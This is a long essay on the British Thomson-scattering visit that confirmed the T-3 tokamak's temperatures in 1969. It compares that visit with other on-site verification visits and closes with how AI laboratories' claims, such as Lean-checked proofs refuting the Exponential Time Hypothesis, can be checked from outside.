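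The total brightness of the scattered light gives the density, since twice as many electrons scatter twice as much light. Density is harder to measure accurately than temperature, which depends only on the relative brightness at different wavelengths, because the experimenters need to know what fraction of the scattered light their instrument catches. One way to find out, which Honoré mentions, is to calibrate the instrument with light scattered from the molecules of an ordinary gas.

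### Too much light

The method's great weakness is that electrons scatter very little light. Barth's description of a later apparatus allows a rough estimate of how much such an instrument would collect from a plasma as thin as T-3's. About one laser photon in 60 trillion would enter the optics, or about 170,000 from a 3-joule pulse of some 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) photons. Losses in the optics and detectors would leave fewer than 10,000 to record. Barth's equipment was built to be unusually sensitive, so the British probably recorded fewer.

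They planned to make up for this with a lot of laser light. Connor and Windsor report that the laser was to run in its "relaxation mode", giving a 30-joule pulse that lasted 30 milliseconds. The team got this to work under T-3 with no plasma in the machine. When the Soviet crew added the plasma, the detectors showed no scattered signal. Impurities in the plasma were glowing much more brightly than expected, and over 30 milliseconds their light swamped the scattered laser light.

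The failure left the British with nothing to report, but it gave their hosts a little support because it suggested that the plasma contained plenty of impurities. The Soviet physicists had blamed impurities for the suspiciously low temperatures they got from the plasma's electrical resistance.

Fortunately the team had also prepared for a second way of running the laser, using a Q-switch, which is a fast optical shutter inside the laser. While the shutter is closed, energy builds up in the ruby, and when it opens, the ruby releases the energy in one very short burst. The laser would then deliver only 3 joules, but within 20 to 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The other members of the team had temporarily returned to Britain, so Robinson had to install the switch without them.

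A laser pulse with a tenth of the energy gave a clearer signal because the detector had to collect light for a much shorter time. The scattered light fell to a tenth, in proportion to the pulse's energy. But the plasma glows all the time, so the amount of unwanted light depends on how long the detector collects it. Cutting that time from 30 milliseconds to 30 nanoseconds, a factor of a million, made the scattered light 100,000 times stronger relative to the plasma's own light.

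The improvement in the measurement is smaller than that, though still large. Experimenters can subtract a steady background but not its random variation, and a detector that counts N photons on average will typically be off by about √N. Suppose the long pulse gives 1,000 scattered photons and 10 million background photons from the plasma. The random variation is then about 3,200 photons, three times the signal, so the signal would go unnoticed. The short pulse would give 100 scattered photons and only 10 from the plasma. The variation in a total of 110 is about 10, so the signal is about ten times the noise. These counts are invented, but they reproduce the signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 that Connor and Windsor report after the change.

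They write that the switch reduced the integration time, the period over which the detector adds up the light, by a factor of 100,000. But their own pulse lengths give a factor of 1 million to 1.5 million. Most likely, 100,000 is the increase in the laser's power. Thirty joules spread over 30 milliseconds is an average of 1 kilowatt, while 3 joules in 30 nanoseconds is 100 megawatts, which is 100,000 times as much. Alternatively, the detectors may have gone on recording after the pulse ended. Barth's detectors recorded for 300 nanoseconds, and the same recording time in 1969 would make the factor exactly 100,000. The switch makes sense under either explanation, though under the second, the detectors in the invented example would record 100 plasma photons with the short pulse instead of 10, and the signal would be about seven times the noise.

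The extra power caused bubbles to form inside the quartz prism that directed the beam into the plasma, and the bubbles blocked the beam. Quartz is normally transparent to red light, but in a very intense beam a material can absorb several photons at once. Barth, planning a similar system in the 1980s, cites a damage threshold for crystal quartz of 6.4 gigawatts per square centimetre, measured with a different laser. A beam of 100 megawatts would reach that level if it narrowed to about 1.4 millimetres across. Connor and Windsor report that Robinson and the Soviet physicists solved the problem, but do not explain how.

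### The readings

Connor and Windsor date the first scattered signal to early July 1969. ITER's account, which draws on Forrest's book, dates the breakthrough to 22 July. The evidence for the later date is an entry in Robinson's notebook, "Indicates Te=1 K eV", and a Polaroid photograph that Forrest considered unambiguous proof of Thomson scattering. The two dates probably refer to different events. A first signal in early July and a first convincing temperature on 22 July would fit both accounts, since seeing some scattered light is easier than measuring enough of it, at enough wavelengths, to calculate a temperature, and the laser had been giving trouble.

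Robinson was the only member of the British team present when he and his Soviet colleagues saw the early July signal. Peacock returned to Moscow at once. By 6 August the team had 88 results, including scans across the plasma from the centre outwards. If most of the results came after 22 July, the team was getting about six a day.

Connor and Windsor write that the results showed temperatures above 1 keV, whereas *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*, the paper in *Nature*, gives a range from 100 eV to 1 keV. The difference at the top is small and may be due to rounding. The 1.05 keV in Wurzel and Hsu's table comes from discharges with a current of 85,000 amperes. The Soviet claim depended on the hottest readings, which reached the level that Artsimovich had announced. The readings near 100 eV need not count against it, because a plasma is cooler near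 its edge, and its temperature also changes with the current and the magnetic field.

The densities agreed less well. The *Nature* paper reports 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre, and according to Connor and Windsor the laser gave densities 50 per cent higher than the Soviet microwave measurements. This also affects the Soviet temperature, which came from dividing the plasma's pressure by its density. If the whole plasma was 50 per cent denser than the Soviet team thought, the same pressure would mean a temperature a third lower.

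The two methods may have measured different things, however. A microwave beam gives an average density along its path through the plasma, including the thin outer parts, while the laser samples one spot. If the density falls off from the centre as a parabola, a common approximation, it is 50 per cent higher at the centre than the average along a line through the centre. That would explain the whole discrepancy, but Connor and Windsor do not specify which part of the plasma they are comparing. Calibration errors could also explain some of the discrepancy. In any case, the laser's temperature measurement did not depend on its density measurement, because the width of the bell curve is the same whether the light is bright or faint.

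*Nature* held back its centenary issue until the paper arrived. In November, two months after Robinson's talk at Dubna, Peacock described the work to American plasma physicists at a meeting in Los Angeles. The news also reached the House of Lords, where one peer asked how anybody could measure a temperature of 10 million degrees and was told, "I suppose they used a very long thermometer."

The Robinsons went home in November, exhausted. The team made its last run on T-3 in December, too late for the *Nature* paper, and recorded the highest temperatures of the visit, 1.5 keV (about 17 million degrees).

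## What did the visit prove, and what did it leave open?

### From temperature to confinement

The British laser measured the temperature and density of T-3's electrons at chosen points in the plasma. Artsimovich had also claimed that T-3 held its heat far longer than Bohm's formula allowed, which laser readings alone could not establish. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* reports only temperatures and densities, but Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) reported to American physicists that the visitors had confirmed both the high temperature and the long confinement time.

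An energy confinement time comes from a calculation. The heat in a hydrogen plasma is

W = 3/2 × nk(Tₑ + Tᵢ) × volume

where n is the density of electrons, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Tₑ and Tᵢ are the electron and ion temperatures. Once the plasma is steady, W divided by the heating power gives the confinement time. In T-3 the current did all the heating, so the power was the current multiplied by the voltage around the ring.

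A confinement time of 3 milliseconds is believable for T-3, because it implies a voltage close to the one at which Princeton later ran similar plasmas. T-3's ring had a radius of about 1 metre and the plasma inside it had a radius of about 15 centimetres, so the plasma's volume was 0.44 cubic metres. Wurzel and Hsu's figures for a current of 85,000 amperes give about 7,300 joules of heat per cubic metre at the centre. If density and temperature both fall towards the edge as parabolas, the average is a third of that, and the whole plasma held about 1,100 joules. With a confinement time of 3 milliseconds, maintaining that heat would take about 360,000 watts, or 4.2 volts at 85,000 amperes. Princeton's plasmas ran at roughly 3 to 4 volts.

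The British supplied only part of this calculation. They measured the electrons, which held nearly four-fifths of the heat. The ion temperature came from Soviet measurements of fast atoms escaping from the plasma, a method that Smirnov credits to the Ioffe Institute in Leningrad. The laser could measure neither the current nor the voltage, so the heating power was calculated from Soviet electrical readings.

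An error in the ion temperature would have mattered little. Even if the ions were completely cold, the estimated confinement time would drop only from 3 milliseconds to 2.3. The heating power is a more serious weakness, because some of the voltage builds up the current's magnetic field instead of heating the plasma. Princeton's physicists called it their most important uncertainty in IAEA's *Plasma Physics and Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research 1971* (1971), the proceedings of a conference in Madison, Wisconsin. For one of their own plasmas, they could only place the heating voltage between 1.8 and 3.9 volts.

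But T-3's confinement time was about twenty times the Bohm time, so even if the true heating power had been double the Soviet figure, the ratio would still have been about ten. The temperature mattered far more, and the British had checked it.

The visit did not settle the confinement time. In *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* (June 1969), Tuck gave it as 20 milliseconds, nearly seven times Wurzel and Hsu's figure. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. For example, one Princeton plasma held 930 joules in its electrons and took in 116,000 watts, which gives a confinement time of 8 milliseconds. Subtracting the power that the electrons radiated or passed to the ions raises the result to 13 milliseconds.

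The British and Soviet temperatures also agreed less closely than the word "confirmed" suggests. At Novosibirsk the Soviet team had reported an *average* electron temperature of nearly 1 keV, whereas the laser measured about 1 keV at the hottest points. In Princeton's larger plasmas the average was only 28 to 43 per cent of the central temperature. If T-3's temperature profile had the same shape, a central temperature of 1 keV would mean an average of about 300 to 400 eV. But T-3's profile may have been flatter, and the two teams may have measured different discharges. Even at 400 eV, a confinement time of 3 milliseconds is almost eight times the Bohm time, which Model C barely reached. The visit therefore supported the claim about confinement, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures imply.

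### The runaway electrons

The laser measurements were a much more decisive answer to Gottlieb's objection that the Soviet physicists had measured runaway electrons. In the earlier example, one runaway electron in a hundred makes a plasma at 200 eV look like 1,000 eV. The laser light would scatter mostly from the other 99. At a scattering angle of 90 degrees, the light scattered from those 99 would fall to 12 per cent of its peak at 40 nanometres from the laser's wavelength, against 65 per cent for a plasma that really was at 1,000 eV. The measured points fitted the bell curve of a hot plasma, as shown in the graph from *Nature* that Connor and Windsor reprint.

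The laser readings proved that T-3's ordinary electrons were themselves hot, but they did not rule out runaway electrons. According to Smirnov, the readings were consistent with the older diamagnetic measurements, so runaways could not have been inflating those measurements several times over.

The British did not measure the temperature of the ions, the particles that fuse. Before the visit, some physicists had objected that measurements based on escaping atoms overstated this temperature, so the Kurchatov group also estimated it from the neutrons that deuterium plasmas emitted. In an interview published with Tuck's article, Artsimovich gave 4.5 million degrees from the atoms and 5 million from the neutrons, each to within 10 per cent. The two figures agreed well, but both measurements were Soviet, and ZETA had given physicists a reason to be careful about inferring temperature from neutrons.

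### How independent were the visitors?

The visit was less independent than an inspection. The hosts operated T-3, and Sannikov, the Soviet co-author, worked on the measurement itself.

The hosts could not have faked the temperature by adjusting T-3's controls. They would have had to send light of the right brightness at each of several wavelengths into the British detectors, and no setting would do that with a cold plasma. They could have shown the visitors only T-3's best discharges, but that would still have been a fair test, because the claim was about what the machine could do. They could more easily have introduced errors through the current and voltage readings, which they controlled, but those errors would have affected only the confinement time.

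A more likely danger was that the visitors would come to want the same answer as their hosts. The Robinsons spent more than a year among Soviet colleagues who took them to the Bolshoi, played football with them and entertained them at Artsimovich's dacha. Culham also stood to gain from the visit, which ITER's history describes as a spectacular trial of the laser method. But a clear reading of 100 eV would have promoted the laser as well as a higher one, and it would have counted against a rival to the pinch machines on which Britain had spent its own money.

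The Soviet invitation is itself evidence for the T-3 results, because people who suspect their own numbers rarely ask a competitor to check them. It is weak evidence, however, because the ZETA team had also been sincere but wrong. The visit also doesn't show how an unwilling host would have behaved.

### Princeton builds its own

American opinion had begun to change before Robinson presented the results at Dubna. By June Artsimovich had spent a month lecturing in the United States, and Tuck, who founded the fusion programme at Los Alamos and worked on rival pinch machines, wrote that Artsimovich now had "a genuine thermonuclear reaction of his own".

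When Gloria Lubkin asked Artsimovich about priorities in an interview, he said he would advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which paid for American fusion research, to wait "one or two years to be absolutely sure of our interpretation". The list of priorities he wrote for the Americans at Los Alamos did not include the tokamak. Results from other machines also cast doubt on Bohm's formula. Lubkin noted that some American machines had confined plasma for longer than it predicted, and at Dubna Tihiro Ohkawa, of the company Gulf General Atomic, reported very long confinement in a different kind of ring-shaped device.

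Not all fusion physicists had been hostile to the Soviet claims before the British visit, but the laser results removed the best reason for waiting. The AEC then pressed Princeton to turn Model C into a tokamak, because Oak Ridge, which was willing to build one from scratch, would have taken longer. Princeton agreed with some reluctance. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Princeton physicists also went to Moscow in 1969 to look at the tokamak for themselves.

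According to ITER's history, Princeton instantly decided to convert its machine and matched T-3 six months later, which is probably too fast. *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971) describes how engineers rebuilt a racetrack-shaped machine as a circular one. Eight months from early August 1969, when the British had their 88 results, is April 1970. Either Princeton proposed the conversion before those results were in, or its tokamak, the ST, made its first plasma in the spring of 1970 at the earliest. The Princeton team's first reports date from 1970.

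By 1971 the ST had reached 1.45 keV with a current of 42,000 amperes, about half that in the T-3 discharge above. Princeton's physicists told the Madison conference that they had "substantial agreement" with T-3 on nearly everything either team could observe directly. The exception was how temperature and density varied between the centre and the edge.

Princeton's measurements were stronger evidence than the visit. Princeton had a different team, its own instruments and a rival design to defend, and its physicists had been among the most prominent doubters. They also measured every quantity from current and voltage to confinement time, including those for which the British had relied on their hosts.

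Building a second machine also exposed an error that the laser temperature measurements, though correct, could not have caught. The Soviet team had estimated how long *particles* stayed in the plasma by measuring the light that hydrogen atoms gave off. The Princeton paper in the IAEA volume traces the error to the conversion from light to atoms, apparently to a factor of ten in a table of atomic constants. At the densities in question, this had made the Soviet particle confinement times about three times too long.

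The ST also helped explain why Model C had done so badly. The heat in the ST's plasma grew roughly with the square of the current, over a more than hundredfold range of heat. The British measurements on T-3 were at the high end of that range. At the low end, where the current was small, the ST did little better than Model C had. The Princeton team could also run a kind of experiment that visitors can seldom run on another laboratory's machine. They deliberately spoiled the symmetry of the ST's magnetic field by 30 per cent, and the confinement time fell by about 30 per cent.

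Other laboratories quickly took up tokamak research after the visit. Shafranov and colleagues write that the research became international in 1970, while several American and European laboratories closed their other lines of work. Oak Ridge presented its tokamak research at Madison. Soviet physicists adopted the visitors' laser method. *Measurement of the electron temperature and density distributions in the plasma* reports laser readings of 0.15 to 1.2 keV on TM-3, the other tokamak in Artsimovich's Novosibirsk claim and one the British had not tested.

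### A long way from a power station

Neither the visit nor the ST showed that fusion power was close. The ST was about the same size as T-3, so its success could not show that a much larger tokamak would behave the same way. Even with the generous confinement time of 20 milliseconds, T-3 was a hundred times short of a reactor in density multiplied by confinement time, and twenty times too cold, according to Tuck's table.

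Another known obstacle was that the current heats a plasma less as the plasma's resistance falls. Artsimovich told Lubkin that this kind of heating could not take a tokamak beyond a few keV and that finding other methods was the main problem for the future. Engineers later heated plasmas with beams of fast atoms and radio waves. By 1998 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U had reached a triple product of 5.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, about 28,000 times that of T-3, according to Wurzel and Hsu. This was still about a thirteenth of ITER's target. The physicists who switched to tokamaks in 1970 had chosen well, but the research would outlast most of their careers.

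### Why it worked

The visit succeeded under conditions that were unusually favourable, and most of them had little to do with lasers:

- The argument turned on one quantity that one instrument could measure. Had Spitzer and Gottlieb doubted the particle confinement times instead, the same equipment would have been of little use.
- The possible answers were far apart. Doubters suspected a plasma several times colder than the Soviet figure, so an error of 20 per cent in the temperature would not have changed the verdict.
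- The visitors had already tested their method on ZETA. Without that, a low reading in Moscow could have meant a cold plasma or a bad laser.
- T-3 could make another plasma whenever the visitors needed one. This probably mattered most, because their first way of running the laser failed.
- The hosts let the visitors alter the machine, including opening the ring to fit windows.
- The visitors had time and local knowledge, thanks to their four long trips and Robinson's early arrival.
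- This branch of fusion research was no longer secret, so the team could publish its results and Princeton could build on them.
- Artsimovich wanted the test and expected to pass it. When the work dragged on and tempers frayed, he still had a reason to keep the visitors there.
- Culham could afford either answer, because its reputation depended on the quality of the measurement.

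## How have other visits to check a disputed claim turned out?

The British visitors to T-3 confirmed their hosts' claim. Visitors rejected the claim in three other cases: Robert Wood's trip to Nancy in 1904, an Argentine commission's inspection of a fusion laboratory in 1952, and a visit by the journal *Nature* to a laboratory near Paris in 1988. Also in 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle an argument about how to measure them.

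### N-rays, 1904

René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced in 1903 that he had found a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after his city. X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier, so another new kind of radiation was easy to believe in. N-rays supposedly came from hot lamps, hardened steel and even the human body, and made a faint spark or a phosphorescent screen glow slightly brighter. Observers judged the change by eye in a dark room. *Rayons N* (1986), a French account, quotes Blondlot's advice to them never to stare at the light but to see it, so to speak, without looking at it.

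Other French laboratories also saw the rays, but many physicists abroad could not. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, some of them discussed the problem at the 1904 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and decided to send someone to Nancy. They chose Wood, an optics expert at Johns Hopkins University who had also exposed fraudulent spiritualists. Blondlot had not asked for the visit, but he received Wood kindly and demonstrated his experiments. Wood brought no equipment. He told his hosts that he couldn't see the effects.

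Wood then tested the observers. In one trial, which his hosts knew about, they watched a screen and called out whenever they thought he had put his hand in the path of the rays. He wrote that they never got it right and that they announced changes in brightness while his hand was still.

Wood ran the more famous trial in secret. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the N-rays into a spectrum, and he located its bright bands by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it. He claimed to detect differences over less than a tenth of a millimetre, but the beam came through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide, which should have blurred details that fine. In the dark, Wood quietly removed the prism. According to *September 1904*, a history from the American Physical Society, Blondlot went on reporting the same pattern, so his readings didn't depend on the prism. This was much better evidence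 than Wood's own failure to see anything, which Blondlot could have blamed on untrained eyes.

Blondlot also had photographs that seemed to show a spark growing brighter, but expectations could still have affected them because the experimenter moved the plate by hand between exposures with and without the rays. In a letter to *Nature*, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, Wood pointed out that someone who knew which exposure was which might unconsciously hold the plate "a fraction of a second longer on one side". He suggested that Blondlot's laboratory repeat the work jointly with Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer, two German physicists who had failed to reproduce it.

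MIT Libraries (2011) credits the letter, published on 29 September 1904, with ending science's interest in N-rays. This is roughly true outside France. That December the French Academy of Sciences gave Blondlot a large prize, though for his work as a whole. In 1906 a French journal proposed a test with two sealed boxes, one containing a supposed source of N-rays and the other a piece of lead. Wood's visit had by then settled the matter for almost everyone but Blondlot, who declined the test because he considered the phenomena too delicate for such a simple experiment.

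### Huemul Island, 1952

On 24 March 1951 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, told reporters that his country had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy". ITER's *Proyecto Huemul* describes the excitement in newspapers around the world. The claim was based on work by Ronald Richter, an Austrian with a secret laboratory on an island in a Patagonian lake. He had published nothing about it, and most foreign physicists scoffed.

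Governments reacted to Richter's claim before anyone had checked it. Shafranov and colleagues recount how a Soviet minister burst into Kurchatov's office in April with a magazine report of Richter's success. Stalin then approved the Soviet programme on 5 May. The news also prompted Lyman Spitzer to think about how to hold a hot plasma, which led him to the stellarator. Independent experts first inspected Richter's apparatus in September 1952, more than 17 months after the announcement.

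Unlike Artsimovich, who invited the British to check his results, Richter refused in 1951 to show his reactors to Cornelis Bakker, a Dutch physicist who later directed the European laboratory CERN. The inspection happened because Perón's own officials lost patience. By most accounts the navy captain Pedro Iraolagoitía persuaded Perón to order it, although Puglisi, writing in an Argentine naval journal, credits Iraolagoitía's predecessor, Colonel González, with a review commission. The visitors included José Balseiro, a young physicist whom the government called back from England, and the engineer Mario Bancora.

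Between 5 and 8 September, Richter ran his machine for the visitors, feeding hydrogen into a powerful electric arc. His radiation counters responded strongly whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in it, but the detectors the visitors had brought did not. Balseiro also calculated that fusion would need about 40 million degrees, while the arc could reach 100,000 at most.

Bancora worked out why Richter's counters had given false readings. Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, translates the end of Bancora's report, which identifies the machine as a "singing arc", a device then about 50 years old. The voltage across an arc falls as the current rises, the opposite of what happens in an ordinary wire, and this can cancel the resistance of the surrounding circuit and keep the current oscillating. A magnetic field and a supply of hydrogen raise the frequency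 to around 300,000 cycles per second, and radio pioneers had used the same arrangement to transmit over more than 500 kilometres. The arc's ultraviolet light and electrical disturbance set off Geiger counters. Adding hydrogen made the counters respond more, as it would have if the hydrogen were fusing, but only because it raised the frequency.

Bancora then built the circuit in his own laboratory and, without any fusion, got the same signals from a counter 1.5 metres away. This undermined Richter's evidence in a way that a failure to find fusion would not have, because Richter could have said that the machine had performed badly that week.

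The government let Richter respond and asked two other physicists, Richard Gans and Antonio Rodríguez, to weigh his response against the reports. They sided with the commission. Soldiers occupied the island in November and found that many of the instruments were not connected. *End of a Project* (Physics Today, 1953) repeated an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter.

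Nobody has seriously revived the fusion claim, but the visit did not settle whether Richter was dishonest or mistaken. Roederer (2003), in *Ronald Richter, Genius or Nut?*, quotes Balseiro on Richter's "surprising lack of knowledge" of the relevant physics and finds it hard to tell whether he was an impostor or a crank. Luzuriaga thinks he deceived himself. Winterberg (2004), in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*, accepts that no fusion occurred but defends the machine as a credible plasma experiment, and compares the false claim to the one for ZETA. His defence relies on what a colleague told him after inspecting the equipment. Luzuriaga suspects that this colleague, who arrived in 1955, saw only dismantled apparatus, whereas Bancora had watched the machine running.

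### Benveniste's dilutions, 1988

Jacques Benveniste ran a laboratory of INSERM, the French medical research institute, at Clamart near Paris. On 30 June 1988 he and 12 co-authors reported in *Nature* that a solution of antibodies still affected human blood cells after they had diluted it so far that no antibodies could remain. A millilitre of solution containing a milligram of antibody holds about 4 × 10¹⁵ antibody molecules, so 16 tenfold dilutions would leave an average of less than one per millilitre. Benveniste's group made up to 120. If the result was right, water somehow kept a trace of what it had once contained, and homeopathy might have a physical basis.

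*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, thought the result must be wrong, but his referees had not found the mistake. He published the paper with a warning to readers, after Benveniste agreed to let a team chosen by *Nature* watch the experiment. Maddox arrived on 4 July with Walter Stewart, an American scientist who investigated misconduct in research, and the magician James Randi. They stayed for five days and used the laboratory's own materials, microscopes and staff.

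The experiment depended on counting cells called basophils, which contain granules that take up a dye. The right kind of antibody makes the cells release their granules, so a person at a microscope counts fewer stained cells. In the early runs, the staff knew which tubes held the diluted antibodies, and the effect appeared. The visitors then arranged three strictly blind runs. They relabelled the tubes with a secret code and sealed the key in an envelope, which Randi taped to the ceiling. In these runs, the high dilutions had no more effect than plain water.

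The counts in the laboratory's notebooks also agreed with one another more closely than random sampling would predict. Anyone who counts about 80 cells in a small sample should expect the count to vary by about √80, or 9, from one sample to the next, however careful the counting. People who know what a count ought to be can produce closer agreement without meaning to, by looking again at the doubtful cells. The visitors also complained that the group set aside periods when the experiment didn't work, and that a homeopathic company, Boiron, paid the salaries of two of the authors. Boiron had paid the visitors' hotel bills as well. In their report, published on 28 July, the visitors called the high-dilution experiments "a delusion".

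Benveniste's reply, in the same issue, compared the visit to the Salem witch trials and McCarthyism, but also made some points that deserve an answer. None of the three visitors was an immunologist, and the staff had worked under great strain, with a magician in the room. He argued that three bad runs in one week could not invalidate several years of results, some from blind trials and some from laboratories in other countries. Scientists who did not believe in the dilutions also disliked the procedure. Maddox had published a paper he disbelieved and then led the investigation himself.

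The complaint about expertise is the weakest, because hiding labels takes no knowledge of immunology, and Randi's job was to notice how people fool themselves. The complaint about time is stronger, because living cells are unpredictable and three failures might only have shown that the experiment was unreliable. But past successes were not enough to defend an effect that depended on whether the staff knew the labels.

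The argument continued after the visit. Benveniste published further positive results in 1991. In 1993 a group at University College London reported in *Nature* that it had found no effect, and he objected that it had not followed his methods. He later claimed that a computer could record the activity of a molecule and play it back into water. The US Department of Defense paid for a test of this claim, and the organisers put Benveniste on a team with a sceptic, a statistician and a specialist in managing conflict. In 2006, after his death, the team reported that it had found no repeatable effect. The test answered most of the objections to the 1988 visit, but it never became as famous as Randi's envelope.

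### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for 16 years. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the delay to disagreement about verification.

Seismologists can detect such explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and the work of Ringdal and Marshall (1989) on tests near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, covers events going back to 1965. Turning a seismic magnitude into a yield is harder. For a given test site, the magnitude *m* depends on the yield *W* roughly as

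m = a + 0.75 log₁₀W

The constant *a* depends on the rock under the site. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Many seismologists put the difference at about 0.35 units of magnitude. Ignoring it would make a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 440. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the limit, and outside experts replied that it had corrected too little for the rock. The Americans needed at least one Soviet explosion whose yield they knew from some other method, because more seismic records could not resolve the dispute.

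In the American method, CORRTEX, a crew lowered an electrical cable into a hole about 10 metres from the shaft that held the bomb. Instruments at the surface sent pulses down the cable, and each pulse reflected off the far end. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and short-circuited it at a point that moved steadily up the hole, so the pulses returned sooner and sooner. If a pulse travelled at speed *v* and returned after time *t*, the remaining cable was *vt*/2 long. From that length and the distance between the holes, the crew could calculate how far the shock had spread at each moment.

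A bigger bomb drives a faster shock. In the same rock, the shock from an explosion with eight times the yield travels twice as far in twice the time. If the distance also grows roughly as the square root of time, the yield is proportional to the sixth power of the distance the shock has reached at a given moment. An error of half a metre in 10 metres would therefore change the calculated yield by about a third, so the visitors had good reason to be particular about the hole. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviet hosts let the Americans drill it with their own rig.

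The two governments agreed to hold two tests, with both teams measuring each explosion. The first was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show American crews loading 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of cable equipment for the flight to Kazakhstan. The British had taken five tonnes of equipment to Moscow. Neither side hid anything about the measurement from the other, and a host could hardly have faked the result, because a small bomb cannot send a large bomb's shock through ten metres of rock.

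The experiment gave seismologists an independently measured explosion to calibrate their formula against, and later analysis found that the distant seismic readings agreed well with the cable measurement. This supported the experts who had wanted the larger correction. The White House instead declared, in a statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988), that the tests had proved the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should lead the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. It issued the statement on the day of the second explosion, before much analysis could have been done.

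In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The rules allowed on-site cable measurements of the larger tests as well as seismic monitoring. Both treaties came into force that December. Better relations between Washington and Moscow surely helped, but the experiment had removed the technical excuse for delay. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used their cable there under the 1974 treaty.

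### How T-3 differed

| Visit | Host's attitude | Instrument | Blind or open | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays, 1904 | Courteous, but had not asked for it | Host's | Blind, partly in secret | A few hours |
| Huemul, 1952 | Hostile; the government ordered it | Visitors' detectors beside the host's | Open | Four days |
| T-3, 1969 | Friendly; the host proposed it | Visitors' | Open | Four trips of about six weeks |
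| Benveniste, 1988 | Agreed in advance, bitter afterwards | Host's | Open, then blind | Five days |
| Nuclear tests, 1988 | Both governments agreed to it | Each team's own | Open | One explosion at each site, after months of preparation |

This table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because its four cases were included for having been written about at length, and people write about visits that end in humiliation or a treaty. A physicist who spends a week in a colleague's laboratory, finds a loose cable and goes home does not appear in the histories. It is also unclear what would count as a success, since Wood's visit got the right answer but failed to convince Blondlot.

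A host's friendliness was a poor guide to whether the claim was true. Blondlot was as welcoming as Artsimovich, but his claim was wrong. A friendly host does give visitors time and permission to alter the apparatus, which mattered a great deal in Moscow and at Semipalatinsk.

Whether a test needed to be blind depended on where human judgement entered the measurement. In Nancy and Clamart a person had to decide whether a screen was brighter or a cell was stained, so the most useful thing a visitor could do was hide the expected answer from that person, and a better microscope would have changed little. The laser and the cable produced signals that several people could examine afterwards, which left less room for wishful thinking but did not remove it. The British knew what temperature Artsimovich had announced when they fitted their curves. The Soviet crew could easily have varied T-3's current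 without telling them, to see whether the laser measurements identified the hotter plasmas, but no account of the visit mentions such a trial.

The length of the visit mattered most when the visitors found nothing. Wood needed only an afternoon because he was testing the observers, and they failed at once. The Culham team needed longer because it had to find a second way of running its laser. If Artsimovich had given the team five days, as Benveniste gave Maddox, it would have gone home without a temperature measurement, and Gottlieb might reasonably have taken that as support for his doubts.

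## Which claims by AI laboratories need a visit to check?

The T-3 measurements took the British team most of a year, and their hosts had to open the machine for them. Such a trip isn't worth arranging when a simpler check will settle the argument, as it will for much of what AI laboratories announce. Anyone can check a published proof, and anyone with an account can test a released model. Outsiders have a harder time judging a model they cannot use or finding out how a laboratory got its result.

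### Mathematical proofs

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition, or to show that none exist. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis even the best possible method needs about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, where c is some constant above zero. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day.

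Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on whether the author was careful, honest or human. But the program cannot check whether the theorem written in code matches the one described in the announcement. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to read the formal statement themselves.

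Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked OpenAI's Lean statement within a day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) treats this difference as a serious fault. The difference matters for how fast the algorithm is, but the weaker limit still grows slowly enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown also objects that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed one. That is a good reason to trust the Lean version over the printed one, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

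Using only OpenAI's published paper, Szeider also worked out that the new algorithm tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. The paper did not mention this. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the refutation will not speed up any real computation.

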